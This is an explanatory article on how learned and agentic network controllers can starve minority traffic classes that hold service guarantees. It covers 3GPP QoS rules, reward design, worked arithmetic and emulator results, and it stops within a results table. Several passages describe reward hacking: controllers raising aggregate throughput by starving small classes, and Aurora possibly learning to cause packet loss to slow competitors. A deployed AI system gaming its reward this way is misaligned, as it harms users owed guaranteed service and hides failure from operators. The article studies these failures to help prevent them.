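# Starvation of Guaranteed Traffic Classes by Learned Network Controllers

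## Traffic classes, service guarantees and the controllers that divide capacity

A communication network carries many kinds of traffic over the same equipment, such as films, telephone calls, water meter readings and control signals for a power grid. Engineers sort this traffic into classes, which are groups of data flows that have the same service requirements and that the network treats alike. Operators guarantee some classes a measurable minimum of service, such as a minimum rate or a delay that most packets will not exceed. Starvation occurs when a class's service stays below its guarantee because capacity that could have met the guarantee went to other classes.

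Networks could starve their users long before machine learning. Researchers and operators now hand part of the work of dividing capacity to controllers that learn by trial and error, or to software agents built on language models. They often judge the result by an aggregate objective, one number summed or averaged over all classes, such as total throughput, average satisfaction or energy saved. A minority class contributes few users, packets or bits, so it hardly affects that number, which may still rise when a controller takes away the class's capacity.

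### How a cell shares its radio capacity

Phones, meters and machines connect to a mobile network by radio through a base station. All the devices in a cell, the area that a base station covers, share the same band of frequencies. 4G and 5G base stations divide this band into narrow subcarriers. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a consortium, writes the standards for mobile networks. Under its *5 Physical Layer*, twelve adjacent subcarriers form one physical resource block (PRB), the smallest unit of radio capacity that a base station allocates, and one carrier holds up to 275 PRBs. With subcarriers 15 kHz apart, a PRB is 180 kHz wide.

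The amount of data a PRB carries depends on the device's signal. A phone with a clear view of the mast can get several times as much data through a PRB as a meter in a basement, because a weak signal forces the base station to use slower and more robust coding. A guarantee in bits per second therefore takes more PRBs to meet when the device has a weak signal.

In the base station, a program called the scheduler reassigns PRBs in every time slot, which lasts a millisecond or less. According to 3GPP's *10 Scheduling*, the scheduler takes into account how much data is waiting for each device and what service it requires, and may also use measurements of radio conditions.

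Operators can also divide the same equipment more coarsely, into slices. A slice is a logical network with its own service requirements and its own share of resources, so a factory and a broadcaster can each rent what looks like a private network on the same masts. A service-level agreement (SLA) is the contract or specification that contains the guarantees for a slice or class. Three standard service types recur in the research. Enhanced mobile broadband (eMBB) covers high-rate uses such as video streaming. Ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC) serves uses such as factory automation and smart grids, two examples from the telecommunications blog 3G4G. Massive machine-type communication (mMTC) connects large numbers of simple devices such as low-power sensors; 3GPP now lists it as massive Internet of Things (MIoT).

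3GPP's *6.1 Network slicing* requires that an operator be able to set a minimum available capacity for a slice, and that growth in other slices not affect this minimum. Under 3GPP's *16.3.3.1 General*, a slice may have dedicated, prioritised or shared radio resources, depending on the implementation and the SLA. 3GPP's *16.3 Network Slicing* lets the base station apply whatever resource policy best serves the SLA. The standards therefore specify the guarantee but let vendors and operators choose how to meet it, which is where learned controllers are used.

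### What a guarantee consists of

Within a slice, service guarantees apply to each quality-of-service (QoS) flow, a stream of packets inside one device's connection. 3GPP's *5.7.2.5 Flow Bit Rates* gives every guaranteed-bit-rate flow two rates, a minimum that the network guarantees and a maximum that the flow may not exceed.

The guaranteed flow bit rate is the minimum rate that the network undertakes to provide, averaged over a time window. For the standard services with a guaranteed rate, the default window is two seconds. A flow guaranteed 1 Mb/s could therefore receive nothing for one second and 2 Mb/s during the next, and the rate guarantee would still be met. Preventing such a gap requires a separate guarantee on delay.

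The maximum flow bit rate is an upper limit. The network may delay or discard whatever a flow sends above it, and between the guaranteed and maximum rates, what the flow gets depends on its priority. A maximum rate guarantees nothing, since a network that delivers no data still stays within it. *What the network promises*, School of Specs' plain-language guide to the standard, lists caps on combined traffic for a single connection, a device, and a device's traffic on one slice, and these guarantee nothing either. An engineer who enters only maximum rates into a controller has therefore not protected any class.

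The standard sets a delay budget, which is the longest time a packet may take between the device and the point where the core network hands traffic to the outside world. 3GPP's *5.7.3.4 Packet Delay Budget* requires that 98% of the packets of an ordinary guaranteed flow arrive within the budget, if the flow stays within its guaranteed rate. The rule is stricter for delay-critical flows, where a late packet counts as lost if the flow has kept to its guaranteed rate and permitted burst size. For flows without a guaranteed rate, the 98% figure applies only when there is no congestion, and applications using them should expect delays and dropped packets when there is.

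The following examples come from the table of standard services in 3GPP's *5.7.4 Standardized 5QI to QoS characteristics mapping*. A lower priority number means higher priority.

| Example service | Guaranteed rate? | Priority level | Delay budget | Packet error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone call | Yes | 20 | 100 ms | 1 in 100 |
| High-voltage electricity distribution | Yes, delay-critical | 21 | 5 ms | 1 in 100,000 |
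| Process automation monitoring | Yes | 30 | 50 ms | 1 in 1,000 |
| Signalling that sets up calls | No | 10 | 100 ms | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Web, e-mail, buffered video | No | 90 | 300 ms | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The electricity row is a good example of a minority class. The standard sets aside 2 ms for the core network, which leaves the radio side 3 ms to deliver a standard burst of 255 bytes. Such traffic adds very little to a count of total bits. The packet error rate in the last column can also be misleading. As School of Specs explains, it limits losses that congestion did not cause, and for an ordinary guaranteed flow a packet that misses its delay budget does not count towards it. An operator who watches only this figure can therefore see a healthy value while a class's packets wait in the queue.

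Two other parameters, with easily confused names, determine which flows take precedence when capacity runs short. The priority level in the table governs scheduling from moment to moment. Under 3GPP's *5.7.3.3 Priority Level*, when the network cannot meet every flow's requirements, it puts those of the flow with the lower number first. Allocation and retention priority, which 3GPP's *5.7.2.2 ARP* defines on a scale from 1 (highest) to 15, governs whether the network accepts a new flow when resources are scarce and which existing flow it releases to make room.

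The standard also includes notification control. When it is on, a base station that can no longer meet a flow's guaranteed rate, delay budget or error rate keeps carrying the flow and notifies the core network, which can tell the application to lower its requirements. The operator can supply a ranked list of fallback guarantees for these cases. A learned controller benefits from the notices only if its designers include them in its observations or scoring.

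### When a shortfall counts as starvation

The definition of starvation contains a comparison with what could have happened, which makes it stricter than everyday use of the word. Suppose that class *k* has a guaranteed rate *g*ₖ and sends enough traffic to use it. The class starves if two conditions hold over many successive averaging windows:

- its actual rate *x*ₖ stays below *g*ₖ;
- some feasible division of the same capacity would have given it *g*ₖ without breaking any other guarantee of equal or higher rank.

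For a delay guarantee, the share of packets that arrive in time takes the place of the rate.

Some congestion fails the second condition. If the guarantees in a cell together need 120 PRBs and the cell has 100, some class will fall short whatever the controller does. The remedy is to admit fewer flows or build more capacity. Fading signals can cause the same shortfall, because meeting the same guarantee suddenly takes more PRBs.

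A deliberate priority decision is a separate case. An operator may rank an ambulance's video link above a paying customer's, and if the customer loses service when the cell cannot carry both, the operator chose that ranking and can defend it. But 3GPP's rule concerns whose *requirements* come first in a shortage. On that reading, a high-ranked class that already has its guaranteed rate has no right to extra capacity while a lower-ranked class lacks its own guaranteed rate. If a controller gives the high-ranked class extra capacity anyway, the lower-ranked class starves.

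Flows with no guarantee can get an unfairly small share of capacity without starving in this sense. If two people download files on ordinary subscriptions and one gets ten times the rate of the other, the split may be unfair, but the slower one was never guaranteed a minimum rate.

### Fixed rules for sharing

Before learned control, engineers divided capacity with fixed rules, which base stations still use. MathWorks' *NR FDD Scheduling Performance Evaluation*, a 5G network simulation example, offers round-robin, proportional-fair and best-channel scheduling. These rules differ considerably in which users they can starve.

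Maximum-rate scheduling, the best-channel option, gives each PRB to the device that can send the most bits through it. If every device always has data waiting, no other rule gives higher total throughput at that moment. A device with a poor signal has to wait while any device with a better signal has data to send, so phones near the mast can completely starve a class of meters in basements. Of the classical rules, this one is closest in aim to a learned controller rewarded for total throughput.

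Strict priority scheduling empties the queue of the top class before serving the next, so a class's risk of starvation depends on its place in the order, not its size. If a higher class offers enough traffic to fill the cell, no class below it is served, including those whose guarantees need only a small share of the capacity. Engineers therefore commonly limit how much the top class may send.

Weighted fair queueing gives each class *k* a weight *w*ₖ. On a link of capacity *C*, a class with data waiting receives at least

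*C* × *w*ₖ / (sum of all weights).

A class with a positive weight never has its share of capacity drop to zero. The guarantee still depends on the weight being large enough, and over radio a fixed share of PRBs does not guarantee a fixed data rate. In a cell with 100 PRBs, a weight of 5% gives a class five PRBs, which may be ample for sensors on a rooftop but too little for the same sensors underground.

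Proportional fairness serves the device with the highest ratio of currently achievable rate to recent average rate. Over time, this maximises the sum of the logarithms of the devices' average rates. A logarithm falls without limit as its argument approaches zero, so the rule never permanently stops serving a device that has data to send. When the devices' signals fluctuate in similar ways, each device gets roughly the same share of the PRBs. The rule does not account for service guarantees, so a class of three devices among a hundred gets about 3% of the capacity whether its guarantee needs 1% or 10%.

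None of these four rules includes the guaranteed rate, so engineers have to secure it by setting weights and priorities or by reserving a minimum share of PRBs for the class.

### Controllers that learn

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed rule with one that a program finds by trial and error. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, give a compact statement of the method. At each step *t* the learning program, or agent, observes a state *s*ₜ, chooses an action *a*ₜ and then receives a number, the reward *r*ₜ. In a cell the state might hold queue lengths and signal quality, and the action might be the number of PRBs for each slice. The agent's policy is its mapping from states to actions. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected value of

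*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away still has about 37% of its weight; with γ = 0.5 almost nothing remains after ten steps. The choice has practical effects. In the simulator that Jay and colleagues used to train Aurora, a controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over the Internet, a discount factor of 0.99 gave good results quickly and 0.5 gave reasonable ones eventually. With 0 the controller learned nothing useful.

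In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy, which lets it handle far more complicated states than a table could. The objective is still a sum of rewards. When each reward is also a total over classes, a gain for one class cancels a loss for another, which can hurt small classes. Training then counts a broken guarantee only as a few missing bits. A guarantee affects the policy only if the designers include it in the reward or impose it as a separate constraint.

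Aurora is also an example of unfairness without starvation. Jay and colleagues trained it with a single sender on a simulated link, for a reward of 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss. The reward does not account for other senders, and they left fairness as an open problem. They warned that an agent trained alongside ordinary Internet traffic might even learn to cause packet loss so that its competitors slow down. *Towards Fair and Efficient Learning-based Congestion Control* (Liao, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports that when several flows shared an 80 Mb/s link, Aurora left its competitors no bandwidth. The paper's own controller, Astraea, was trained with many flows at once and with fairness in the reward. It averaged 0.991 on Jain's index, which is 1 when all flows get the same rate and 1/*N* when one of *N* flows takes everything. Aurora's behaviour seems to depend on its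 training, though. *Fair-Aurora* (Mbrice and Liu, 2026), a course report that uses a simplified simulator, gives an index of about 0.90 for two Aurora flows. Mbrice and Liu suspect that random packet loss during training had made their version quick to back off. Against a flow of CUBIC, the standard method in Linux, their Aurora got 9.5 times its rival's rate. Yet CUBIC lost on average only about a quarter of the rate it reached alone, so much of that gap probably reflects how badly CUBIC does on such links. None of these flows held a guarantee, and Jain's index does not account for guarantees, so even a perfectly equal split can starve a class whose guarantee exceeds an equal share.

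### Where controllers sit in an open radio network

In a traditional radio network, the vendor of the base station also supplies the software that runs it. Open RAN, or O-RAN, splits the base station into parts with open interfaces, so that other companies and researchers can write control programs for it. These programs run on a platform called the RAN intelligent controller, which has two levels. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes xApps, which react to measurements from the radio network in less than a second, and rApps, which optimise policy over longer periods.

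The scheduler runs faster than both rApps and xApps. Typically, an rApp would set the broad policy for the evening's traffic, an xApp would adjust each slice's share of PRBs as demand changes, and the scheduler would assign individual PRBs within those shares. A class can therefore starve even when the scheduler works perfectly, because its slice's share is too small.

Lu and colleagues list why such controllers are hard to move from a simulator into a production network. Measurements arrive late and aggregated, and the numbers of users and cells keep changing. Independently written xApps and rApps may act on the same resources and undo each other's decisions. A policy that performs well in simulation may not do so on real equipment. Aggregated measurements seem especially problematic for minority classes, since an average over a cell can hide a class that makes up 2% of it.

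An agentic controller adds a language model that works towards a goal over several steps. It can read a request in ordinary language, plan a response, call software tools to inspect or reconfigure the network, and check the outcome. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (Ameur, Mekrache and colleagues, 2026) connects this to intent-based networking, in which an operator states the desired result (the intent) and leaves the configuration to software. The paper divides the process into five stages: the system captures the requirement, translates it into settings for each part of the network, reconciles it with competing requests for resources, activates the settings, and monitors whether the network complies.

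With an agent, a guarantee can be lost at a different point than with reinforcement learning. A reinforcement-learned controller has a fixed reward that an engineer can read and criticise before training. An agent may have to work out what a phrase like "keep the factory responsive" means in milliseconds, and how much weight to give it against another request. The translation and reconciliation stages are the obvious places where a small class could lose its guarantee. However, an agent can look up an SLA that nobody wrote into a reward.

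### What operators run in 2026

Rakuten Mobile, a Japanese operator with more than ten million subscribers, uses an automatic loop to save energy in its live radio network, as its engineers Soldani, Nahi and colleagues (2026) describe in *6G*. The loop collects data at 15-minute intervals, forecasts conditions, makes a decision for each cell and applies it without human action. The set of possible actions is small: it can cut the transmitting antennas of a 4G cell from four to two, and it can lock or unlock a 5G cell. It reverses a change when performance indicators deteriorate, and it refers repeated failures to staff. The company estimates that the loop saves about 20% of the radio network's energy, but nobody outside the company has measured the saving. In February 2026 TM Forum, an industry association, gave the scenario a score of 4.0 for autonomy, but it validated only the assessment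 method and the supporting evidence, not the network's actual performance.

Rakuten Mobile also uses a language model to recommend how much computing capacity its software should get, and people approve the recommendations. Agentic workflows help to diagnose and repair faults in the radio network and to investigate the availability of the system that handles calls. Soldani and colleagues present their accounts of these two workflows as operational records, not as controlled experiments or independent audits.

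As Soldani and colleagues describe them, none of these systems is responsible for dividing PRBs among traffic classes. The energy loop comes closest, because switching off an antenna or a cell leaves less capacity to divide. Its safeguard is the automatic reversal, but if the indicators that trigger it are averages over a whole cell, a small class could lose its guarantee without causing a reversal.

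One operator's account is not enough to describe the whole industry. Almost all the evidence on starvation by learned controllers comes from simulators, emulators and laboratory testbeds. Such experiments can show that a controller will starve a class under stated conditions, but not whether this has ever happened to customers of a commercial network.

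## A worked example: one cell, two classes and a total-throughput reward

This example uses an invented cell with 100 PRBs and two traffic classes. Broadband always has data waiting, has no guarantee, and carries 0.5 Mb/s on each PRB. Telemetry comes from devices at the edge of the cell, where the weak signal limits it to 0.1 Mb/s per PRB. The operator guarantees telemetry 1 Mb/s, which takes 10 PRBs, and for now the devices send exactly 1 Mb/s. The example leaves out queues and interference so that readers can check every step on paper.

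If the controller gives telemetry *n* PRBs, the total throughput in Mb/s is

0.5 × (100 − *n*) + 0.1 × *n* = 50 − 0.4*n*.

Each PRB that moves from broadband to telemetry lowers the total by 0.4 Mb/s. The total is 50 Mb/s if telemetry gets nothing and 46 Mb/s if it gets its 10 PRBs. A controller rewarded for total throughput will therefore give telemetry nothing. This is starvation in the strict sense, because giving telemetry 10 PRBs would have met its guarantee without breaking any other.

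The result does not depend on any flaw in the learning method. Maximum-rate scheduling would also leave telemetry with nothing, for the same reason. Better training leaves telemetry worse off, because a half-trained controller might give it a few PRBs by accident.

### A weight on telemetry and its threshold

The obvious repair is to count telemetry's traffic more heavily. With a weight *w* on telemetry, the controller maximises

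0.5 × (100 − *n*) + *w* × 0.1 × *n* = 50 + (0.1*w* − 0.5) × *n*.

The bracket is negative while *w* is below 5, so the best choice of *n* is still zero. Once *w* exceeds 5, the bracket is positive and the controller carries everything that telemetry sends. This threshold is the ratio of the two classes' data rates per PRB, 0.5 to 0.1. At exactly 5, every division of the PRBs gets the same score of 50. An engineer who tries weights of 2, 3 and 4 will see no change and may conclude that weighting does not work.

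A weight above the threshold can leave too little capacity for broadband. Suppose a software fault makes the telemetry devices send 8 Mb/s instead of 1. With a weight of 6, the controller gives them 80 PRBs and broadband falls from 45 to 10 Mb/s, although the operator guaranteed telemetry only 1 Mb/s. No weight reliably makes the controller stop at the 10 PRBs needed to meet that guarantee.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a similar result for a small problem with curved functions. The problem is to minimise cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The right answer is *x* = arcsin ε. If the limit is replaced by a penalty of *c* × sin *x*, no value of *c* gives this answer. Any *c* below 1 gives *x* = π/2, where sin *x* exceeds the limit. Any *c* above 1 gives *x* = 0, which keeps sin *x* far below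 the limit but makes the objective substantially worse.

Weighted sums of this kind are common in learned slicing. *DORA* (2025), a controller that divides PRBs among slices, uses weights of 0.5 for URLLC, 0.4 for eMBB and 0.1 for mMTC. Each slice has a score between −1 and 0, and the mMTC score is −1 when the network serves none of its devices. The printed formula has the sign reversed, but eMBB is clearly meant to lose points for falling short of its 7 Mb/s target. On that reading, serving no mMTC devices lowers the reward by 0.1, the same as letting average eMBB throughput fall a quarter below its target. Probably no operator would knowingly accept that trade-off.

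### When the signal changes

If telemetry's channel quality halves, each PRB carries 0.05 Mb/s. Meeting the guarantee then takes 20 PRBs and lowers total throughput to 41 Mb/s. The threshold weight doubles to 0.5 / 0.05 = 10. A weight of 6, which protected telemetry before, now starves it, even though the controller's settings haven't changed. If the signal alternates between the two levels, a weight of 6 gives telemetry full service in the good periods and none in the bad ones.

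The alternative is to write the guarantee as a constraint:

maximise total throughput, subject to telemetry receiving at least 1 Mb/s.

This gives 10 PRBs before the signal weakens and 20 afterwards, with the same instruction. The 1 Mb/s figure comes directly from the SLA, whereas the threshold weight depends on radio conditions that the designers may not know. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about reinforcement learning in general, where suitable weights depend on how the environment responds to actions, which the agent does not know at the start. Ramirez and colleagues add that a constraint level has the same units as the quantity it limits, so it carries over from one problem to another more easily than a weight does.

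A constraint that needs no retuning can still be hard to satisfy. The controller has to detect that the signal has weakened and allocate the extra 10 PRBs, and a learned policy that met the guarantee in training may violate it under new conditions. Some methods automatically adjust the weight while a guarantee is being violated, but they still have to learn the right value from experience.

### What concave utilities change

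The usual way to protect weak users is to maximise a concave utility, a score that rises more slowly the more a user already has. The standard choice is the logarithm, which gives proportional fairness. *A Converse Result on Convergence Time for Opportunistic Wireless Scheduling* (Neely, 2020) gives an example in which user 1 can receive 20 units of data per slot and user 2 can receive 19. Maximising the sum of the average rates gives user 1 a rate of 20 and user 2 a rate of 0. Maximising the sum of their logarithms splits the time equally, for rates of 10 and 9.5.

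The logarithm rules out complete exclusion, but it does not aim at any particular rate, as the two-class cell shows. Let both classes always have data waiting, and let the controller maximise

log(0.5 × (100 − *n*)) + log(0.1 × *n*).

When the designers add up the logarithms of the two classes' throughputs, the rates per PRB only add constants, so the best *n* is 50 whatever the signal. Telemetry gets 5 Mb/s, five times its guarantee, and broadband falls to 25 Mb/s. If the designers instead add up logarithms over devices, and the cell has 98 broadband phones and 2 telemetry devices, each device gets one PRB. The telemetry devices together then get 0.2 Mb/s, a fifth of the guarantee. Neither formula includes the guarantee, so whether telemetry receives it here depends on whether the designers count classes or devices.

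The table compares these objectives when both classes always have data waiting. Each cell gives telemetry's rate and then broadband's, in Mb/s.

| Objective | Telemetry at 0.1 Mb/s per PRB | Telemetry at 0.05 Mb/s per PRB |
|---|---|---|
| Total throughput | 0 and 50 | 0 and 50 |
| Weight of 6 on telemetry | 10 and 0 | 0 and 50 |
| Logarithm of each class's rate | 5 and 25 | 2.5 and 25 |
| Logarithm of each device's rate | 0.2 and 49 | 0.1 and 49 |
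| Total throughput, with telemetry at 1 Mb/s or more | 1 and 45 | 1 and 40 |

A computer cannot use log 0, which is minus infinity, as a reward, so designers often replace log *x* with log(1 + *cx*) for some constant *c*, as Neely notes. Zero service then has a finite score, and starvation becomes possible again. In the two-class cell, setting the derivative to zero shows that the reward is highest when telemetry gets 50 − 4/*c* PRBs, or none if that number is negative. With *c* = 0.1, telemetry gets 10 PRBs, which happens to be exactly what it needs. After the signal halves, the formula becomes 50 − 9/*c*, and telemetry gets nothing with the same *c*.

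The logarithm is fair only when it applies to average rates over time, but a reinforcement learning agent usually adds up a reward for every slot. In Neely's example, only one user can transmit in a slot. If the reward in each slot is log(1 + *cx*) summed over the two users, serving user 1 always scores slightly more, because 20 is more than 19. The agent will therefore serve user 1 every time, despite the concave function in its reward.

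Concavity can also come from the physics. In the simulations of *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026), the controller sets transmission power, and a user's data rate grows only logarithmically with power, so concentrating power on one user brings diminishing returns. The reward had no fairness term, yet a standard deep Q-network reached 0.738 on Jain's index with three users, varying by about 0.19 either way between training runs. With five users, the index fell to 0.649. Giving everyone equal power scored 0.910 with three users. The two-class cell lacks this accidental protection because a class's rate is proportional to its PRBs.

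Fair scheduling can also reduce total throughput. Destounis, Paschos and Gesbert (2018), in *Selective Fair Scheduling over Fading Channels*, simulated a base station with ten ordinary users and then added users whose channels were 20 dB weaker, a factor of 100. A proportionally fair scheduler's total throughput was almost 10% below the maximum with one weak user and 40% below it with ten. Their own scheduler temporarily blocks some users and shares capacity fairly among the rest, but it still needs a separate SLA constraint to make sure that subscribers get service often enough.

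### How reports hide a failed class

Suppose again that 2 of the cell's 100 users belong to the telemetry class, and that the controller starves both. If every broadband user is satisfied, average user satisfaction is 98%. The entire telemetry class has failed, but an operator could easily read this figure as a healthy cell with a couple of unlucky customers.

A fairness index may not reveal the failure. If the 98 broadband users get equal service and the 2 telemetry users get none, Jain's index over users is 98² / (100 × 98) = 0.98. The failure becomes obvious only when the report lists satisfaction separately for broadband (100%) and telemetry (0%).

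Meanwhile, broadband throughput is 50 Mb/s instead of 45, an 11% gain for 98% of the users. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns about this pattern. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole in the reward instead of doing the intended task, and Bista writes that in networks it "often looks like performance improvement". An agent may raise average service quality by starving users at the edge of a cell, or reduce packet loss by rejecting difficult traffic.

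Bista illustrates this with invented figures for a controller that divides a company's traffic between a reliable link and a cheap one. One policy delivers 115 Mb/s on average, but 5% of its URLLC packets take 9.8 ms or longer, against a limit of 6 ms. The other averages 98 Mb/s, and 5% of its URLLC packets take 5.4 ms or longer. A reward based on average throughput favors the first policy, which breaks the SLA. Bista recommends publishing results for each class, the score of the worst class, and the delay of the slowest packets. In the two-class cell, the worst-class score would be zero.

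The textbook also suggests running scripted policies that exploit suspected loopholes, which takes little effort and can be done before any training. An engineer could write one policy that gives telemetry nothing and another that gives it 10 PRBs, then compute the reward of each. If the first scores 50 and the second 46, the reward is wrong and training won't fix it.

Averages also cause trouble when a class needs very high reliability. *Prediction-based Hybrid Slicing Framework for Service Level Agreement Guarantee in Mobility Scenarios* (2022) considers a slice for connected vehicles that may have to meet its SLA 99.99% of the time. Going from 99% to 99.99% removes 99 of every 100 failures but raises a linear reward by only about 1%. The paper therefore uses an exponential reward, which rises more steeply as satisfaction approaches 100%. This strengthens the agent's incentive to remove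 the last failures, though how much depends on the curve the designers chose.

### Too few examples to learn from

A learned controller can also neglect a class whose weight is high enough. Suppose telemetry has a weight of 6 in the original cell but sends data in only one time slot out of 10,000. A perfect optimiser would still serve it every time, because the best action in that slot does not depend on how often such slots occur. But a neural network learns from samples, and almost all of them come from slots with no telemetry. Mistakes in the rare slots add so little to the network's average training error that it may never correct them.

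*Knowledge-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning in 5G Scheduler Design* (2020) traces the difficulty to the critic, the part of many learning systems that estimates how good an action is. The critic in its 5G scheduler produces a single number for the long-term reward of all users together, so it cannot show that one user is getting poor service. It also trains on past experiences sampled with equal probability, so rare situations seldom appear in training and the critic's estimates for them are inaccurate.

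Gracla, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Scheduling via Weight Anchoring*, tested the effect of rare priority messages in a simulated cell with five users and ten resource blocks. Occasionally a message became a priority message, which the scheduler had to deliver in full within one time step. The penalty was 5 points for missing a priority message and 1 point for letting an ordinary message time out. In the realistic setting, the chance of a priority message was 0.01% per step, so 300,000 steps of training would contain only a few dozen. The network learned from random batches of 256 steps, and only about one batch in 40 would include a priority message.

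The scheduler trained under these conditions missed far more priority messages than schedulers trained on them more often. One trained only on priority messages handled them well but did worse overall. A scheduler trained with priority messages at a frequency of 20% at least matched the first one's overall reward and missed far fewer priority messages. But when Gracla and colleagues trained it further in a simulation with no priority messages, it entirely lost the ability to handle them. This is worrying for any controller that keeps learning after installation, since a month with little traffic from a rare class could erase what it had learned about that class.

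The paper's own method, weight anchoring, first trains a network on priority messages, then penalises later changes to the parameters that matter most for handling them. A scheduler trained this way kept its ability to handle priority messages through the same period without them. The results come from one small simulated cell, and an engineer must still choose how strong the penalty should be.

### Would a large enough penalty solve the problem?

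A larger weight can protect telemetry, but it can also starve broadband. *REAL* (2025), which describes learned xApps for open radio networks, suggests that one might set URLLC's weight far above broadband's if URLLC must absolutely not suffer violations. In the two-class cell, a weight of 100 protects telemetry in both signal conditions, but the controller then acts as a strict priority scheduler. If telemetry's traffic grows to 10 Mb/s in the original signal conditions, it fills the whole cell and broadband gets nothing.

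A better version of the idea penalises only the shortfall. The controller maximises total throughput minus *p* times the amount by which telemetry falls below 1 Mb/s. Each PRB given to telemetry still reduces total throughput by 0.4 Mb/s, but up to the tenth PRB it also reduces the shortfall by 0.1 Mb/s. Any *p* above 4 therefore makes the controller choose exactly 10 PRBs, whatever the telemetry demand. After the signal halves, *p* has to exceed 9. Setting *p* to 100 works in both cases and takes no more from broadband than the guarantee requires.

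The objection is therefore partly right. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on the violation itself from their criticism and consider them a sound way to handle constraints. *A DRL-Driven Optimization of RAN Slice Resource Partitioning for V2X SLA Compliance* (2026) uses a related reward for slices that serve connected vehicles. The agent earns reward for broadband throughput only when the vehicle slices meet their SLA, and otherwise receives a penalty that grows with the severity of the violation. In the two-class cell, a rule like this would remove the agent's incentive to violate telemetry's guarantee to carry more broadband traffic.

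The size of the penalty still matters when the future is uncertain. Suppose an xApp has to fix telemetry's share before it knows the signal, and the signal halves in 1% of periods. With 10 PRBs, telemetry misses its guarantee in those periods. With 20, it always meets the guarantee, but broadband loses 5 of its 45 Mb/s to PRBs that are idle 99% of the time. Each extra PRB reduces broadband throughput by 0.5 Mb/s and prevents an average telemetry shortfall of only 0.0005 Mb/s, so the controller reserves the extra PRBs only if *p* is above about 1,000. It would reserve them with a penalty of 2,000 but not with a penalty of 500. The SLA should determine whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable, but here that depends on a penalty that an engineer may have chosen for quite different reasons.

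A large penalty does the most damage when the guarantee cannot be met. If the telemetry signal drops to 0.005 Mb/s per PRB, all 100 PRBs together can carry only half the guaranteed rate. With any *p* above 99, the controller still gives them all to telemetry, so broadband gets nothing and the guarantee is still not met. Under a hard constraint, the problem would have no solution, which at least forces the designers to decide beforehand what the controller should do.

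Ramirez and colleagues measured how a badly chosen weight affects accuracy in an ordinary classification task, where the model's average predicted probability for one category had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest failed the requirement, and the six largest exceeded it by more than necessary. Of those six, the weight that came closest to 70% gave 74% accuracy, while a method that adjusted the weight during training reached 84%. They concede that a finer search might have found a good fixed weight. But each attempt takes a full training run, and a network controller might need a new search whenever traffic or radio conditions change.

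For some requirements, no fixed set of weights ensures that an agent learns a suitable policy, even though one exists. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place between them. If a visit to one region earns more than a visit to the other, the agent never goes to the less rewarding one. If the rewards are equal, it can stay in one region, or alternate between that region and the middle, without losing any reward. The same could happen with two guaranteed classes that compete for capacity, if their guarantees apply to averages over a long period.

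A larger penalty also does not supply more examples of a rare class. If telemetry appears in a few dozen of 300,000 training steps, multiplying its penalty by 1,000 leaves the network with the same steps to learn from, but makes each correction much larger and more erratic.

Fixed weights also make it easier to abandon a guarantee without anyone noticing, a point that Ramirez and colleagues make about machine learning in general. In the original cell, lowering telemetry's weight from 6 to 4 ends its service, but the change looks like routine tuning. By contrast, lowering a constraint from 1 Mb/s to 0.5 Mb/s visibly changes what the operator agreed to provide, and the customer can object.

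## Twelve learned controllers on the Colosseum emulator

A team from Northeastern University and Dell measured a conflict between broadband and a small class of devices, similar to the one in the imaginary two-class cell. *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based xApps in O-RAN* (Tsampazi, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) compares twelve learned xApps that divided one base station's capacity among three slices. The team used Colosseum, a laboratory emulator with 128 pairs of servers and radios. The radios are real, but programmable hardware between them imitates the effects of distance, obstacles and interference, in this case for part of Rome.

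### The cell and its reward

The base station had 50 PRBs and served six users, two in each slice. Each broadband (eMBB) user requested a constant 4 Mb/s. Traffic for the others arrived at random, averaging 89.3 kb/s for each URLLC user and 44.6 kb/s for each mMTC user. The mMTC slice had a third of the users but about 1% of the offered traffic.

An xApp could control the number of PRBs for each slice, the scheduling rule within each slice, or both. The team trained the xApps offline, on data from 89 hours of earlier Colosseum experiments, because the O-RAN specifications do not allow untrained controllers on a network. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy.

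The reward at each step was a weighted sum:

*w*₁ × broadband throughput + *w*₂ × mMTC packets sent − *w*₃ × URLLC data waiting in the buffer.

Each quantity is an average over the slice's users. The buffer stands in for delay because a base station cannot measure delay all the way to the receiving application. *PandORA* (2024), a larger study by the same group, lists the weights as 72.04 per Mb/s, 0.229 per packet and 0.00005 per byte. At these weights, one more mMTC packet counts as much as 3.2 kb/s of broadband throughput. URLLC counts for even less, since the fullest buffer in the group's historical data, at 20,186 bytes, would subtract about one point, the same as losing 14 kb/s of broadband throughput.

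### Same weights, different losers

The table gives median results for five of the controllers. Its last column gives scores calculated by applying the original weights to those medians. The scores are only a rough guide, because training maximised a discounted sum of averages. URLLC adds nothing to them, since its median buffer was empty every time.

| What the xApp controls | Discount factor | mMTC weight in training | Broadband (Mb/s) | mMTC packets | Score at original weights |
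|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRB shares and scheduling | 0.5 | 0.229 | 4.168 | 16 | 304 |
| PRB shares only | 0.5 | 0.229 | 4.114 | 26 | 302 |
| PRB shares only | 0.99 | 0.229 | 3.636 | 37 | 270 |
| Scheduling only | 0.99 | 0.229 | 2.125 | 25 | 159 |
| PRB shares and scheduling | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.208 | 21 | 308 |

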